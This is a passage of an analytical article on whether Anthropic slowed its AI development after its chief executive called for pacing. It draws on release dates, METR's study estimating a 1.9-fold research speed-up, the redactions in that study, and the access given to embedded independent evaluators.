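The dates of the Fable releases show no slowdown. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which 9to5Mac reported in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (September 2026), 84 days after Fable 5. It then took 69 days to release Fable 5.2, and most of that period came after Amodei's first essay. The government's suspension of Fable 5 in June may have lengthened the first gap, and two gaps are too few to establish a trend.

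By Freedom Bunker's count, Google made four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November, which doesn't suggest restraint either. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on a coding index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that led Amodei to call for a slower pace. Google has not broken a promise, because Hassabis had not promised any delay.

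Models are released months after they are trained, so the autumn's launches are weak evidence about training since September. If Anthropic starts its next training run in January, and training and testing take several months, customers might see the effect around the middle of 2027. A checker should compare release dates again then.

A release list also leaves out models that a laboratory has trained but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that were still unreleased in early November. Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. The last run therefore ended around the time of Amodei's first essay or after it. This doesn't contradict the essay, in which Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training.

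### METR's study of Anthropic

The Indian Express took those dates from a study that METR published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

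METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

speed-up = yearly rise in the index since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so in one year Anthropic made about as much progress as it used to make in two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate, which included other evidence, was also roughly double, but that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Other ways of analysing the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models.

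METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people. If that is right, restricting the use of new models in research is a sensible way to slow a laboratory, though Anthropic's restriction lasts only 14 days. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because people answered quickly and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

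The index may exaggerate the improvement because it relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But further automation could speed up progress even more. METR saw nothing that would clearly prevent this over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

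The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models. Anyone relying on public test scores would therefore probably underestimate Anthropic's pace.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers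 "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions aren't evidence of the second, because a company that cared only about the first would have redacted the same passages.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It still contradicted Anthropic, concluding that the company's public August risk report understated the acceleration in AI development at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

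The study is useful as a baseline because it gives a rough estimate of how fast Anthropic would go without pacing. It doesn't show that the company ignored its chief executive's call, because most of the year it measured came before 12 September.

That baseline also puts the six-week delay in proportion. Suppose Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and spent the other 46 weeks of the year advancing at 1.9 times its old pace:

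average pace = 1.9 × 46 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.7

Even a complete standstill during the delay would leave Anthropic well above its earlier pace, and the delay is far from a standstill. Anthropic would have to stand still for about 25 weeks of the year to return to that pace. METR could repeat its measurement in 2027, but the confidence interval is so wide that the result could only reveal a slowdown much larger than a fall from 1.9 to 1.7.

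### What the embedded evaluators can see

McCandlish wrote that the November study was separate from the embedded evaluation Amodei promised and began well before it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, while its embedded evaluators from METR face narrower limits on what they can publish.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes evaluators who would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees. They could report incidents and verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody had settled how to pay for them.

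According to the same announcement, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such evaluations. The American Conservative was therefore wrong to say that Anthropic hired Accenture for $1 billion, although Accenture still has a conflict of interest.

METR's team had started by 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says six METR employees got company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how it designs its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*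 says METR can state publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. Those at the middle level get less information but can publish without permission. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

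Anthropic has therefore quickly kept most of its clearest promise from September. thezvi praises the commitment but argues that the laboratories have not delivered full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. That criticism seems right about model design, which many of Anthropic's own researchers can presumably study. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would judge the scheme by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

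However, METR's team of six is large enough to check dates. It could look for the original plan to begin pretraining in November, find out when Anthropic decided to change it, and confirm in January whether the run has started. It could also check the records of which research used a new model during its first 14 days. Anthropic might object, because it describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, although none of this obviously falls within the categories it may redact. If METR published those dates, it would answer the strongest complaint about the delay, which is that only Anthropic can tell whether it happened.
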